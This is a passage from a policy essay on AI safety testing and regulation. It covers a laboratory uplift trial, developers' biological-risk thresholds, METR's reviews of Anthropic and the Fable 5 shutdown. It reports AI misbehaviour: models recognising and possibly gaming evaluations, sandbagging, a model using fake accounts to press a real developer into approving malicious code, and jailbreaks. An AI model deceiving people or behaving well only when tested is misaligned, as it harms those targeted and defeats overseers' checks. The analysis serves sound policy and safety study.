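| Growing cells, regular attenders only | 79.7% | 62.5% | 1.28 | P = 0.025 |
| A "typical" task, estimated from all five | – | – | 1.42 | 95% interval 0.74 to 2.62 |

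A ratio above 1 means the AI group did better. The P value is the chance of a difference at least this large in the AI group's favour if the models had no effect.

The interval for the main outcome is so wide that AI models could have cut a beginner's chance of success by three-quarters or multiplied it by more than two and a half. Suppose a law barred the release of any model that at least doubled a beginner's chance of completing the core tasks. This trial could not show whether the models reached that threshold, because the interval includes both no effect and a doubling.

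The interval is wide because hardly any participants finished. The team had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. By a standard formula, a 90% chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6% would require about 350 people in each group, more than four times the number who took part.

The other results suggest a real but modest benefit. The AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps tracked and grew cells successfully about six days sooner. The estimate of 1.42 for a typical task combines evidence from all five tasks. It deserves less weight because the team chose this analysis after the main one proved uninformative. Its interval also includes a doubling, but the analysis does make very large effects, such as a fivefold increase, unlikely for these models and users.

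The trial measured what beginners with four hours of training got out of the models, which is realistic, but a skilled user might have got much more. In the AI group, 40% never uploaded an image to a model, and people who used the models more did no better at growing cells. The models often gave wrong answers about which DNA and chemicals to use, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Hong and colleagues advise against treating their results as an estimate of the worst case.

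The trial was also easier than reality in some ways, since participants didn't have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory. After the study ended, but before anyone knew which group had done better, the team cut the pass mark for producing the virus to a fifth of the original. The correction was reasonable, but if careful researchers couldn't set the right pass mark in advance, a legislator is unlikely to do so.

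A more basic problem for a legal duty is how long a trial takes to produce published results. The trial ended in August 2025, and the paper came out the following February. Anthropic alone made three major releases between early September and mid-November 2026. Requiring such a trial before every release would stop most releases, while requiring one every year would produce results about models that many users had already replaced.

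### Judgement in place of a score

Anthropic runs many smaller tests on each model and then makes a judgement. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 describes two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one, CB-1, if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It reaches CB-2 if it could do the work of the experts whose scarcity limits the development of new weapons.

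The company judged that Mythos 5.1 had reached CB-1 but not CB-2, "with some uncertainty", and kept extra biological safeguards on the version for general use. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published three weeks later, reports the same verdict, partly because Opus 5.5 still had several weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below CB-2. These verdicts are more worrying than the results of the laboratory trial, but they may well be right, since the models are more than a year newer than those in the trial.

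Anthropic's thresholds lead to decisions, which is one of the five things a law needs. But it is unclear what evidence would put a model over the higher threshold, CB-2. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes results from an exercise in which teams spent up to 16 hours on a difficult research problem with the help of Mythos 5.2. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' reports without the model would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for reports produced with Opus 5.5. But no report scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz agreed that the model probably fell short of CB-2, but wanted to know what higher number would have led Anthropic to a different conclusion.

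Most participants (27 of 32) also said they couldn't have completed the task in the time allowed without the model. This is weak evidence of uplift, because in the Active Site trial, people without AI became more convinced over the eight weeks that it would have helped them, while those who had it became less convinced that it helped.

Developers can change their thresholds. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists updated thresholds for novel weapons and for the automation of AI research. These updates may have been sensible, but developers' freedom to make them weakens the Illinois act.

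Much less is known about specialised models that researchers train on proteins or genomes instead of text. Aharony (2026), in *We need more empirical research on biological AI model safety*, argues that basic measurements are missing, such as how well a model trained without viral sequences can still work with viruses. Epoch AI lists more than a thousand biological models, but the list doesn't show what each one enables. Larger biological models don't consistently outperform smaller ones, so size is a poor guide. Aharony acknowledges that general-purpose AI may make these models irrelevant, or that laboratory skill may remain the main obstacle. For now, lawmakers who wanted to require a safety test for a protein design tool would have few tests to choose from.

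### Models that notice they are being tested

Alignment evaluations test whether a model tends to act as its developer intends, for example by checking whether it deceives its user or breaks rules to finish a task. An extra difficulty with these evaluations is that the model may recognise that it is being tested.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tested a version of Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) cites a stricter measure from Anthropic's own audit, which used tools for reading a model's internal activity. Awareness of a test appeared to shape a concrete choice in 43% of the transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5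 and 32% for Opus 5. Anthropic published little about whether awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much, and cheema reasonably objects that readers can't tell how much to discount the results.

This problem affects tests of behaviour more than tests of knowledge. Recognising a test doesn't help a model answer a hard virology question correctly. A model can deliberately score below its ability, so a low score is less trustworthy than a high one, but testers can look for signs of this, such as poor results only on dangerous subjects. Good behaviour is much easier to produce, because almost any capable model can be honest for the length of a test. A pass may therefore show only that the model identified what the testers wanted.

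A hypothetical example shows how much less informative a test could be if models recognise it. Suppose that one new model in ten would behave dangerously in real use, and that a test catches 90% of the dangerous models that don't recognise it and never fails a safe one. If no dangerous model recognises the test, a pass lowers the chance that a model is dangerous from 10% to about 1%. If dangerous models recognise the test 96% of the time and behave perfectly whenever they do, the test catches fewer than 4% of them, and a pass lowers the chance only to 9.7%.

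That case is pessimistic because it assumes the model behaves better whenever it suspects it is being tested. Repeating the test in many different settings would also help, if the settings the model fails to recognise as tests resemble the ones where it would do harm. But nobody knows the true error rate, and a law would need at least a rough figure.

Bad behaviour in a test is more informative. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that during an AISI cyber evaluation in July 2026, the model used fake accounts to press a real software developer outside the test to approve malicious code. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the situation in simulations. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in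 situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people.

Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence even if the model seems to have thought that the situation wasn't real. This is sound advice, since a model that wrongly decides that people are simulated can hurt them. But a regulator could use such a test only to fail models, not to pass them. Newer models behaved better than Mythos 5, and XenoSpectrum reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether the improvement came from better training or greater awareness of being tested.

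### METR's reviews of Anthropic

A regulator might hope an independent expert could weigh all this evidence and reach a verdict. METR has tried to do this for Anthropic several times. In October 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examined the company's claim that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of catastrophe through misalignment (pursuing aims their developer did not intend).

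Anthropic argues that its models probably lack strong abilities to act covertly, that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely, and that its safeguards would probably limit the harm in any case. METR's best guess was also that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. It gave much less credit to the alignment training and the safeguards. The reviewers called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that the methods would detect a higher risk.

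The review was fairly light. The reviewers relied solely on Anthropic's internal report and had no way to check the company's evidence. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part of the review, but it redacted nothing, and the reviewers did not change any of their conclusions.

More access to company data did not settle METR's questions about how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. In its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR found that the company's February 2026 report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk from automated R&D was very low. Anthropic shared extensive private data for the August report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risk was low, but considers it plausible that the models had already crossed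 the company's early warning threshold.

Two competent parties could disagree about whether Anthropic has crossed a threshold. According to Mowshowitz, METR estimated that AI was making research at Anthropic about 1.9 times as fast, and possibly up to 3 times. The system card for Opus 5.5 reports that the company's own measures did not show a sustained doubling. If the threshold is a doubling, as that wording suggests, METR's estimate is too uncertain to show whether the company has crossed it. Outsiders can't do much better, because Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative", according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said it did so because the details could help other developers move faster.

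Outside testers also depend on the developer for access. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without submitting it to AISI. Jones (2026), in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*, describes this as the first time the company had bypassed the institute. AISI tested the next version, but it had no power to require access to either.

Ajeya Cotra thinks that people who want outsiders to verify and audit AI companies may be asking for more than the science can yet support. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control, and that companies rarely make claims about risk that could be clearly disproved. It is also hard to tell whether training has made a model safer or just taught it to do well on the benchmarks.

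### What a law could rest on now

Testing can still be useful to a legislator because it can show that a weak model lacks a dangerous capability, even if it can't show that a strong model is safe. If a model fails at every step of a dangerous task after skilled testers have tried hard to make it succeed, it hardly matters whether the model would attempt the task on its own. METR has used this reasoning since at least its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), where it agreed that the risk was low, partly on the basis of limited capabilities.

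The argument is good, but it gets weaker with each new generation of models. In the system card for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing recent incidents. Question sets can already no longer rule out dangerous biology capabilities in the leading models, since those models can beat most experts. They could still do so for many smaller models, or identify a cheap distilled model that deserves a closer look even though it falls below every compute threshold.

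Supporters of mandates also argue that a legal duty would create demand for better tests. The history of NIST's benchmark gives this argument some support. The shortage of tests for biological design tools, which few laws cover, is also consistent with it, although Aharony also points to a shortage of people with the right skills. But no law required the Active Site trial, which received funding from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, and from Sentinel Bio. And if a mandate accepts a cheap, weak test, companies have little reason to pay for an eight-week laboratory trial. Peppin and colleagues' warning therefore applies most strongly to a mandate that sets no quality standard.

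A legal duty can attach to the process of testing instead of the score. Most current laws on testing already work this way, but they could require a much better process. A law could require a developer to state before a test which result would change its decision, to test the model without its safety filters, and to use a comparison group whenever it makes a claim about uplift. Hong and colleagues voluntarily did the equivalent by registering their main outcome before the trial began and fixing their analysis before they knew which group was which. A law could also give outside evaluators a right of access and remove the developer's right to veto what the evaluators publish.

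A company could follow all these steps and still release a dangerous model, because a duty of this kind produces evidence and leaves the decision to someone else. For biological knowledge, a legislator could reasonably go further and require strong biological safeguards for any model that outperforms most experts on an approved set of questions. A developer could gain an exemption by showing through a well-run trial that the model gives people little practical help. The questions are cheaper to run than a trial, so they would be used to screen models first, and only developers who wanted an exemption would have to pay for a trial. Some harmless models would end up with filters that annoy biologists, but that error is tolerable. No similar rule would work yet for a model's behaviour, because a badly behaved model could pass any current test by recognising that it was being tested.

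## What each field had ready when governments acted

AI governance had few precise requests to make, partly because its tests were weak and partly because, for years, some of the field's main funders did not know what to ask for.

Luke Muehlhauser ran the AI governance programme at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that had made grants in the field since about 2015. In *A personal take on longtermist AI governance* (2021), he wrote that it was hard to know which "intermediate goals" would clearly improve the outcome of very powerful AI. He had spent hundreds of hours discussing this with other veterans of the field, and they agreed on very little. They disagreed, for example, about whether faster or slower AI progress would be safer.

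Muehlhauser described three bottlenecks. Very few people both shared his concern with the distant future and had the skills for policy work. Nobody could forecast well enough to tell helpful goals from harmful ones. The missing research was also hard to hand to outsiders, because they would approach the questions from a different angle. He felt that agreement had been harder to reach than in biosecurity, which his foundation also funded. He mainly advised newcomers to build skills and credibility for a later "crunch time", which was reasonable career advice but would not produce draft rules.

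### Fifty-three goals and twelve ideas

In October and November 2022, the think tank Rethink Priorities ran a survey on AI governance for Open Philanthropy. The team invited 229 people it believed to be knowledgeable and received 107 responses (MichaelA and MaxRa, 2023, *Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance*). It asked them how they would feel about funding for each of 53 goals, and what other goals they would add. It also asked for their overall plan for managing powerful AI, when they expected such AI to arrive, and how likely they thought it was to cause an existential catastrophe.

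The survey defined an intermediate goal as more specific than reducing the risk of AI accidents but less specific than a particular intervention. One of its examples, from global health, was developing better or cheaper malaria vaccines. So even if every respondent had supported a goal, someone would still have had to work out which body should adopt what rule. The results were also hard for an official to come across. The team put its summary in an online folder and set conditions on sharing it, and for the first few months readers had to request access.

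*Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance* took place just before OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022. In a comment under another copy of the survey, a team member regretted the timing because events since then had opened "various policy windows" that the survey could not take into account.

Experts agreed much more readily about what AI companies should do. *Towards best practices in AGI safety* (2023) was a separate survey with 51 responses, and participants on average agreed with all 50 of its statements. 98% of them agreed that laboratories should test for dangerous capabilities before release and let third parties audit their models. But people who want such tests can still disagree about which results should stop a release.

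By April 2023 Muehlhauser was willing to name 12 policies that he tentatively favoured, in a list that Lizka (2023) reposted in full as *12 tentative ideas for US AI policy (Luke Muehlhauser)*. He wrote that much had changed in two years and that, after recent advances in AI, many people were asking him for ideas. Demand had probably grown more than certainty. He warned that any of the 12 could turn out to be harmful, and that to his knowledge nobody had worked one out in enough detail for a government to implement it immediately. (He had also joined Anthropic's board, though he held no shares and wrote in a personal capacity.)

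The economist Tyler Cowen, whose response appears under Lizka's post, opposed several of the ideas. He called the proposal for security features on chips a recipe for "a complete surveillance society". He was less hostile to tracking chips, licensing models, and requiring security and testing, but did not know how strict the standards would be or who would apply them. Both are fair questions that the list did not answer.

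The table shows how six of the ideas had fared in the United States by December 2026.

| Idea from 2023 | Closest American rule | How close it comes |
|---|---|---|
| Reports of AI incidents | Laws in California, New York and Illinois | Close, though only California's is in force |
| Safety tests, some by an independent auditor | The same three laws | Partial. Developers choose their own tests, and the Illinois auditor need not test the model |
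| Tracking and licensing of frontier models | President Biden's 2023 order, then state registration | Partial. The order required reports until 2025, and no state requires a licence |
| Export controls on frontier models | A January 2025 rule for models above 10²⁶ FLOP | Close, but the Trump administration abandoned the rule within months |
| Strict information security | California's requirement that developers publish their security practices | Weak, because the state sets no standard |
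| Means of rapid shutdown | California's SB 1047 | None. The governor vetoed the bill |

Incident reporting has done best. It was also one of the easiest ideas to specify, because Muehlhauser could point to existing rules on aviation accidents and data breaches.

### Mythos opens a policy window

In the 1980s the political scientist John Kingdon offered an explanation of why some proposals suddenly succeed after years of neglect. He described three streams that develop largely independently: the problems officials consider urgent, the solutions specialists have worked out, and the political mood. A policy window opens when the three come together, often after a shock or an election. It may close within months, which favors people who have a solution ready.

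An opportunity for AI policy arose on 7 April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. According to SecureWorld's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos Autonomously Discovers, Exploits Zero-Days* (2026), the model could find previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser and write working attacks on them after a single prompt. Earlier models could find flaws but rarely exploit them.

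Anthropic did not release the model to the public. Its *Project Glasswing* describes how Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft and other partners used the model to find and fix weaknesses in their own software first. More than 40 other organisations that maintain critical software also got access, and Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits. By then the model had found thousands of unknown flaws.

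Mythos changed Kingdon's first stream, because officials could now see a specific danger to power grids, banks and hospitals. The politics also changed. The Trump administration began its term by revoking Biden's order on AI. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* points out that this discarded a scheme for the Commerce Department to collect developers' red-teaming results, which could have revealed this kind of risk. Pompilio's *White House Releases Executive Order on AI* (2026) reports that by 22 May 2026, when a draft of the June order leaked, the administration was planning to review advanced models.

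### The first week of June

Washington received proposals on both technologies that week. Khan (2026) reports in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* that OpenAI published a blueprint for federal regulation on 2 June and that its chief executive, Sam Altman, met congressional leaders the same week. Representatives Obernolte and Trahan were circulating a discussion draft. On 3 June, supporters of DNA screening published their letter to Congress. NSCEB (2026), the congressional commission on biotechnology, counted 69 signatories.

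An official who wanted to act on both subjects would have found this material:

| What the official needs | Synthetic DNA | AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Text to start from | Federal guidance from 2010 and 2023, the 2024 framework and a Senate bill | State laws, a House discussion draft and companies' proposals |
| A duty that companies already carry out | Screening of orders and customers | Tests that each developer designs for its own models |
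| A definition of a bad result | A match to a sequence of concern, from a customer with no good reason to want it | None that developers agreed on |
| A response to a bad result | The seller refuses the order | The developer decides |
| An outside check | NIST's benchmark for screening tools, and fake orders | Reviews by outsiders whom the developer lets in |

On the DNA side, nobody had yet written the official list of sequences that the Senate bill called for, and specialists still disagreed about short fragments. But these gaps concerned details of a duty that the larger suppliers had carried out for years.

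The AI proposals disagreed about more basic questions, such as whether outsiders should test a model before its release. The order of 2 June, which set up only a voluntary review, did not settle that question. Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* says that the order divided the testing among several security agencies, although the government already had a specialist body for it, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

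The government was slow to act on DNA screening even though a proposal was ready. Its replacement for the 2024 framework came 15 months late, and Congress has still not passed a screening law. When the White House did act, it could require specific steps that suppliers knew how to take. It acted on AI models within days, but had no such steps to require.

### Ninety minutes

On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public, with safeguards meant to keep users from its most dangerous hacking abilities. The next day Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for mandatory third-party testing in four areas, according to Just Security: cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three.

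The government withdrew the model from the market two days later. Transformer's *Is Fable the wakeup call DC needed?* reconstructs the events from press reports. The Commerce Department and CAISI had tested Fable before its release and not told Anthropic to hold it back. Researchers at Amazon then got the model to disclose flaws in some software. An independent expert thought the finding unimportant, but Amazon's chief executive mentioned it to administration officials, who were alarmed. The officials reportedly gave Anthropic 90 minutes to act.

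Officials used export controls, which limit what foreigners may receive. The Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to block every foreign national, including its own foreign employees, from accessing Fable 5 and Mythos 5. To comply, the company switched off both models for all customers. The Memo's *Public access delays to intelligence & the Claude Fable 5 ban* (2026) calls this the first export control on a commercial language model already in use. Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* objects that the public has never seen the criteria.

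Export controls made little sense for this problem. If a jailbreak (a way around a model's safeguards) makes Fable dangerous, the model is dangerous in the hands of an American criminal too. But officials already had the power to impose export controls and could use it the same day.

Work on a better standard began after the shutdown. Transformer reports that by 18 June, Anthropic and the White House were discussing common benchmarks for judging a jailbreak. These would cover how far it bypassed the safeguards, what abilities it exposed and what the practical consequences were. This outline was sensible, and someone could have written it before April.

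The government eased the restrictions gradually. In late June it let about 100 named American companies and agencies use the models, while new OpenAI models faced the same limits, according to the technology analyst Benedict Evans (2026). The Commerce Department later lifted the restrictions but kept the right to reimpose them. The Center for AI Safety's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release* describes a letter in which the Commerce Secretary reportedly said that Anthropic had agreed to work with the government on future releases. The June order had ruled out mandatory licensing, but officials were now negotiating releases one company at a time.

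In July, others were still proposing ways to fill the gap. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind suggested a standards body that would develop benchmarks for AI risks and use them to evaluate new models before broad release (SiliconANGLE, 2026).

### Who had failed to prepare?

Joshua Achiam, then at OpenAI, argued in June that the AI safety community had failed to prepare standards a government could adopt. Others replied that people had proposed standards and that opponents had blocked them.

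In a post that Transformer quotes, Achiam also worried that the Fable dispute could end up "normalizing electronic citizenship verification" for people who want to use software. His worry was reasonable, because a rule that depends on users' nationality gives companies a reason to check it.

The best evidence for the reply is SB 1047, a 2024 California bill. According to Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill*, it would have required developers to write a safety protocol with test procedures, undergo an annual outside audit and be able to shut a model down. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) records that Google, Meta, OpenAI and many trade associations mobilised against it, arguing that the state should regulate harmful uses of AI instead of how companies develop it. Governor Newsom vetoed it. The loss of Biden's reporting scheme a few months later also supports the reply,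 because two years of red-teaming results would have been useful for writing a standard.

Achiam's own employer was therefore among the opponents. This makes "the safety community" too narrow a target, though it doesn't make his argument wrong. The opposition also extended beyond the industry. Kohler and Klaus (2024) observe in *A Heated California Debate Offers Lessons for AI Safety Governance* that the bill exposed divisions within the AI community.

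However, SB 1047 did not contain the standard that officials needed in June 2026. Brookings defended the bill partly because it left developers to design the details of their own protocols. The bill's successor, SB 53, "does not prescribe any particular standards", according to a California State Assembly analysis. In his list, Muehlhauser called for "extra-stringent" testing without saying what a model would have to do to fail.

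These proposals included a duty to test and a body to enforce it, both of which opponents had blocked, but no pass mark. The pre-release test of Fable shows why a pass mark matters. Officials had access to the model and examined it, which is roughly what supporters of mandatory testing want, but they had no agreed way to decide whether a weakness found later was serious enough to justify a recall.

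The record therefore supports both Achiam's claim that a standard was missing and his critics' claim that a law was missing. The lack of a law partly explains the lack of a standard, since people have less reason to write a detailed standard when nobody has the power to apply it. But a company or non-profit could have published a scale for judging jailbreaks without anyone's permission, as DNA suppliers did with their screening rules before any government asked. AI developers were in the best position to do so because they had the models and the records of attempted jailbreaks.

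A ready standard might not have changed the outcome. Transformer could not tell whether security concerns or dislike of Anthropic had motivated the administration. Officials acting out of dislike could have ignored a published scale, though the scale would have made their decision harder to defend.

Evans found it funny that safety activists had spent years asking for restrictions and then complained when they got some. That is a little unfair, because someone can consistently want a law with public criteria and object to a secret decision. But the activists could have made that case more easily if they had been able to point to the criteria they wanted.

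Congress did make use of what the states had managed to write. TheZvi's *AI #179 Part 2* describes July's FRONTIER Act as essentially a federal version of the California and New York laws. As Kingdon's account would predict, Congress got a bill quickly because a tested text existed, and the bill kept that text's provision letting developers choose their own thresholds.

### Too many researchers?

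Some campaigners blame the field's lack of preparation on how it spends its money. In 2025 one of them estimated that AI governance had at least three researchers for every advocate, and argued that many good proposals therefore never reached anyone with the power to adopt them. One example, similar to an idea on Muehlhauser's list, was a waiver that would let AI companies discuss safety standards without breaking antitrust law. Researchers had argued for it years earlier, but nobody had drafted a letter for the responsible official to sign.

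On this view, writing the actual document is the most useful thing a researcher can do, because it forces them to make choices they could avoid in a paper. When advocates took a model bill to Congress, staff often asked which department would run the proposed office. The advocates had considered NIST, but learned from its employees that the agency did not want to enforce AI safety rules.

In 2021, Muehlhauser had made almost the opposite diagnosis, that the field needed more research before it could know what to ask for. Both diagnoses may have been right when they were made, since there were many more proposals to choose from by 2025. The three-to-one ratio is only a rough estimate from someone who wanted funders to pay for more advocacy.

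The argument is convincing about the antitrust waiver but less so about Fable. There was no standard for jailbreaks, so more lobbyists could not have promoted one. Too few people both understood the models and could write rules. In DNA screening, some people with both technical and policy expertise worked at the companies that would have to follow the rule. James Diggans, for example, heads both policy and biosecurity at Twist Bioscience, according to Quartz (2026).

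### Preparing for a biological Mythos

SecureBio, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous biological abilities, expects something similar to happen in biology. Its *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* argues that governments would do even worse if they improvised then. Security experts had known for years roughly which abilities would make a model useful to hackers. In biology, a model's user still has to obtain materials and make things work in a laboratory, so there is no such clear line and the danger is more likely to grow gradually.

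The group tracks this with an index that combines a model's scores on several biology benchmarks, from troubleshooting experiments to writing code for laboratory machines. Scores have risen with successive generations of models. Some newer models score lower than their predecessors, but only because developers trained them to refuse risky questions.

SecureBio wants the federal government to do three things:

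- It should require an independent biological evaluation of any model that it buys or uses, and protect developers from some liability if they submit to tests and fix what the testers find.
- It should encourage standard tests, run with the same settings each time, so that scores are comparable between models and over time.
- It should set a national standard for access, so that people whose identity nobody has checked do not get a model's most advanced biological abilities by default.

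These proposals are more developed than the 2023 list. The purchasing rule has a clear trigger. Like the grant condition for synthetic DNA, it would use government spending to influence companies the government does not otherwise regulate. Virginia has taken a smaller step by ordering a study of independent bodies that would check AI systems developers choose to submit.

The proposals still lack what was missing in June, a decision on who can declare that a model has crossed a threshold and what should happen next. SecureBio acknowledges that policymakers would have to settle both. A reader commenting on the article also asks whether a higher score on the index means a beginner becomes more dangerous in a real laboratory. The Active Site trial is a reason for caution, because its participants rarely completed the core tasks even with models that did well on written questions.

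After a biological shock, officials would have at least one measure ready, DNA screening. If a new model turned out to be alarmingly good at designing pathogens, the White House could bring forward the October 2027 screening deadline, and Congress could revive the bills that would extend screening to private buyers. But officials would again have to decide what counted as too dangerous in a model after it was already in use.

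## Asking early or waiting for evidence

A measure that is ready before a shock has to be written while the danger is still partly hypothetical. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described this problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). People can easily change a young technology, but they don't know enough about its effects to say how. By the time they do, too much depends on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. Croy (1996) retells Collingridge's example of the car in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*. A government could easily have influenced the car's design in 1908, but nobody could then have foreseen the air pollution.

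In *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) call the current version of this problem the "evidence dilemma". Governments may entrench measures that don't work if they act too early, or leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait. Collingridge worried mainly that control gets harder with time, whereas Bengio and colleagues worry more that AI changes faster than researchers can study it, so evidence may describe models that people have stopped using. Ziosi and colleagues restated the dilemma in November 2026, but added that some hypothetical risks had become documented ones over the previous year, such as models gaining unauthorised access to outside databases.

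Collingridge thought people could manage the dilemma by preferring decisions that are easy to correct, meaning that they can discover a mistake quickly and undo it cheaply. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, complain that researchers often cite the dilemma without engaging with his remedies. Croy objects that flexibility costs money, and someone who can't predict a technology's effects can't tell how much flexibility to buy. But he also points out that ignorance is rarely total. For example, people could foresee much more about the electric car in 1990 than about the car in 1908.

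*Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, finds that governments have coped fairly well with new technologies that do harm in familiar ways, but have struggled with loosely defined ones, in which it includes AI and synthetic biology. Rules on DNA screening avoid much of this difficulty because they cover a single product, synthetic DNA, and biologists already know how pathogens cause disease. Anyone proposing a rule for AI first has to choose which harm it should prevent.

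### The case for waiting

Laws tend to last, whether they are good or bad. In close US state referendums since 1900, passing a policy raised its chance of being in force 20, 40 or even 100 years later by more than 40 percentage points. Acts of Congress show a similar pattern. Executive measures are easier to reverse, as the 2024 DNA framework showed. The persistence of laws is a reason to wait only if early laws are more likely to be bad, which they probably are when people don't yet understand the technology.

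Numerical limits can be especially hard to change. Genus and Stirling describe how one scientist, Kehoe, dominated lead research in the 1930s and how his findings led to a mistaken limit for safe exposure. In AI, the threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP has lasted longer than the 2023 order that introduced it. *Architecture Without an Architect* (2026), a review of a book on AI governance, adds that some early attempts to regulate online activity went too far.

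A failed campaign can also damage its supporters' credibility, since legislators who hear that disaster is close and then see none may not listen the next time. The evidence for this is mixed. Gill, Lang and Pearson-Merkowitz (2023), in *The aftermath of ballot box success and failure*, studied local votes on land preservation and found that voters seemed to respond well when supporters revised a proposal that had failed. Land preservation is an easier case, though, because its supporters don't have to predict a catastrophe. California's SB 53 succeeded a year after the veto of SB 1047, which fits a pattern in Congress, where failed policies often pass later in a weaker form. Campaigns that lose may therefore more often have to give up part of their proposal than all of it.

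Waiting is most attractive when legislators would learn a lot from a short delay, as has often been the case with AI. Someone drafting a compute threshold in early 2024 had not seen OpenAI's first reasoning model or DeepSeek's cheap one. Within a year, both had weakened the link between training compute and ability.

### The case for moving early

Some of what a rule needs takes years to build. Winter and Bullock argue in *Radical Optionality* that governments that start building capacity only once the risks are unmistakable will probably be too late to respond proportionately. NIST's benchmark for DNA screening supports their argument. It took about two years from the order that prompted it, so a government that waited for an attack before starting could not have verified screening within a month.

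The first clear evidence of a risk may be the harm itself. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) give the example of the space shuttle Challenger, which flew successfully nine times before it exploded in 1986. Its record had encouraged engineers to neglect safety warnings. Some mistakes with AI are also irreversible. Bengio and colleagues note that a developer can't recall a model after publishing its parameters. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) argues that when failures spread through a connected system, a well-informed response may come too late to work.

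The Google DeepMind paper *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) rejects waiting for conclusive evidence where the harm would be severe, but defers risks that depend on abilities not yet in sight. It expects researchers to notice those risks in time, provided that safety research speeds up in parallel. This is a reasonable way to set priorities, but legislators cannot easily check whether that condition holds.

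Casper and colleagues mainly argue that demanding proof favours inaction, because the companies a rule would bind hold much of the evidence. When Microsoft's Bing Chat began threatening users in 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on the cause. Researchers also tend to study harms that are easy to measure, and many of them have worked for large technology companies or taken their money.

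Tobacco and fossil fuel companies delayed regulation for years by calling for more research. Casper and colleagues print quotations from those debates beside one from the opponents of SB 1047 and invite the reader to guess which is which. The comparison is effective but a little unfair, because nobody in 2024 had evidence of catastrophic harm from AI comparable to the evidence against smoking in 1965, when the tobacco quotation appeared. The US Surgeon General had concluded a year earlier that smoking causes lung cancer.

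### How much evidence is enough?

Casper and colleagues were replying in part to a 2024 article by Rishi Bommasani and sixteen other researchers, who argued that if policymakers pursue "highly committal policy", the risks should meet "a high evidentiary standard". Casper and colleagues found the article's proposed milestones so vague that existing reports had arguably already met them. They also objected that five of the seventeen researchers had undisclosed ties to companies, including Meta. Several have since disclosed such ties. The ties are a good reason to read the argument carefully, but they don't show that it is wrong.

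Casper and colleagues instead distinguish two kinds of regulation. Substantive regulation limits what developers may do with their systems, and process regulation limits how they do it. In food regulation, banning an ingredient is substantive and requiring a nutrition label is process. They accept that limited evidence can be a legitimate reason to delay substantive regulation, but think it is a reason to adopt process regulation sooner, because process regulation produces information.

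They list 15 process measures, such as registering models, reporting incidents and protecting whistleblowers. By their count, the European Union had nine of these fully in place in February 2025, and the United States had one, a government AI institute. California, New York and Illinois have since enacted versions of several others, which suggests legislators could specify such measures without settling how dangerous AI is.

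The line between the two kinds is less clear in practice. Registration is a small burden, but a duty to get an outside risk assessment before release could delay a model for as long as a temporary ban. Companies also fear that process rules will lead to stricter ones. Casper and colleagues reply that this would happen only if the new information persuaded legislators, and that a democracy shouldn't be protected from information. This is a good answer to the fear of stricter rules, but it doesn't address the burden of an outside assessment.

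By mid-2025, supporters of evidence-based policy had moved much closer to this position. They wanted governments to encourage testing before release, make companies disclose more about safety, protect outside researchers from legal threats, and track harms after release. The remaining dispute is mostly about burdensome rules, such as licences and bans. Supporters of a high standard of evidence want evidence of marginal risk, the danger that AI adds to what people can already do with tools like search engines. Marginal risk is the right thing to measure, but measuring it is very hard, as the Active Site trial showed.

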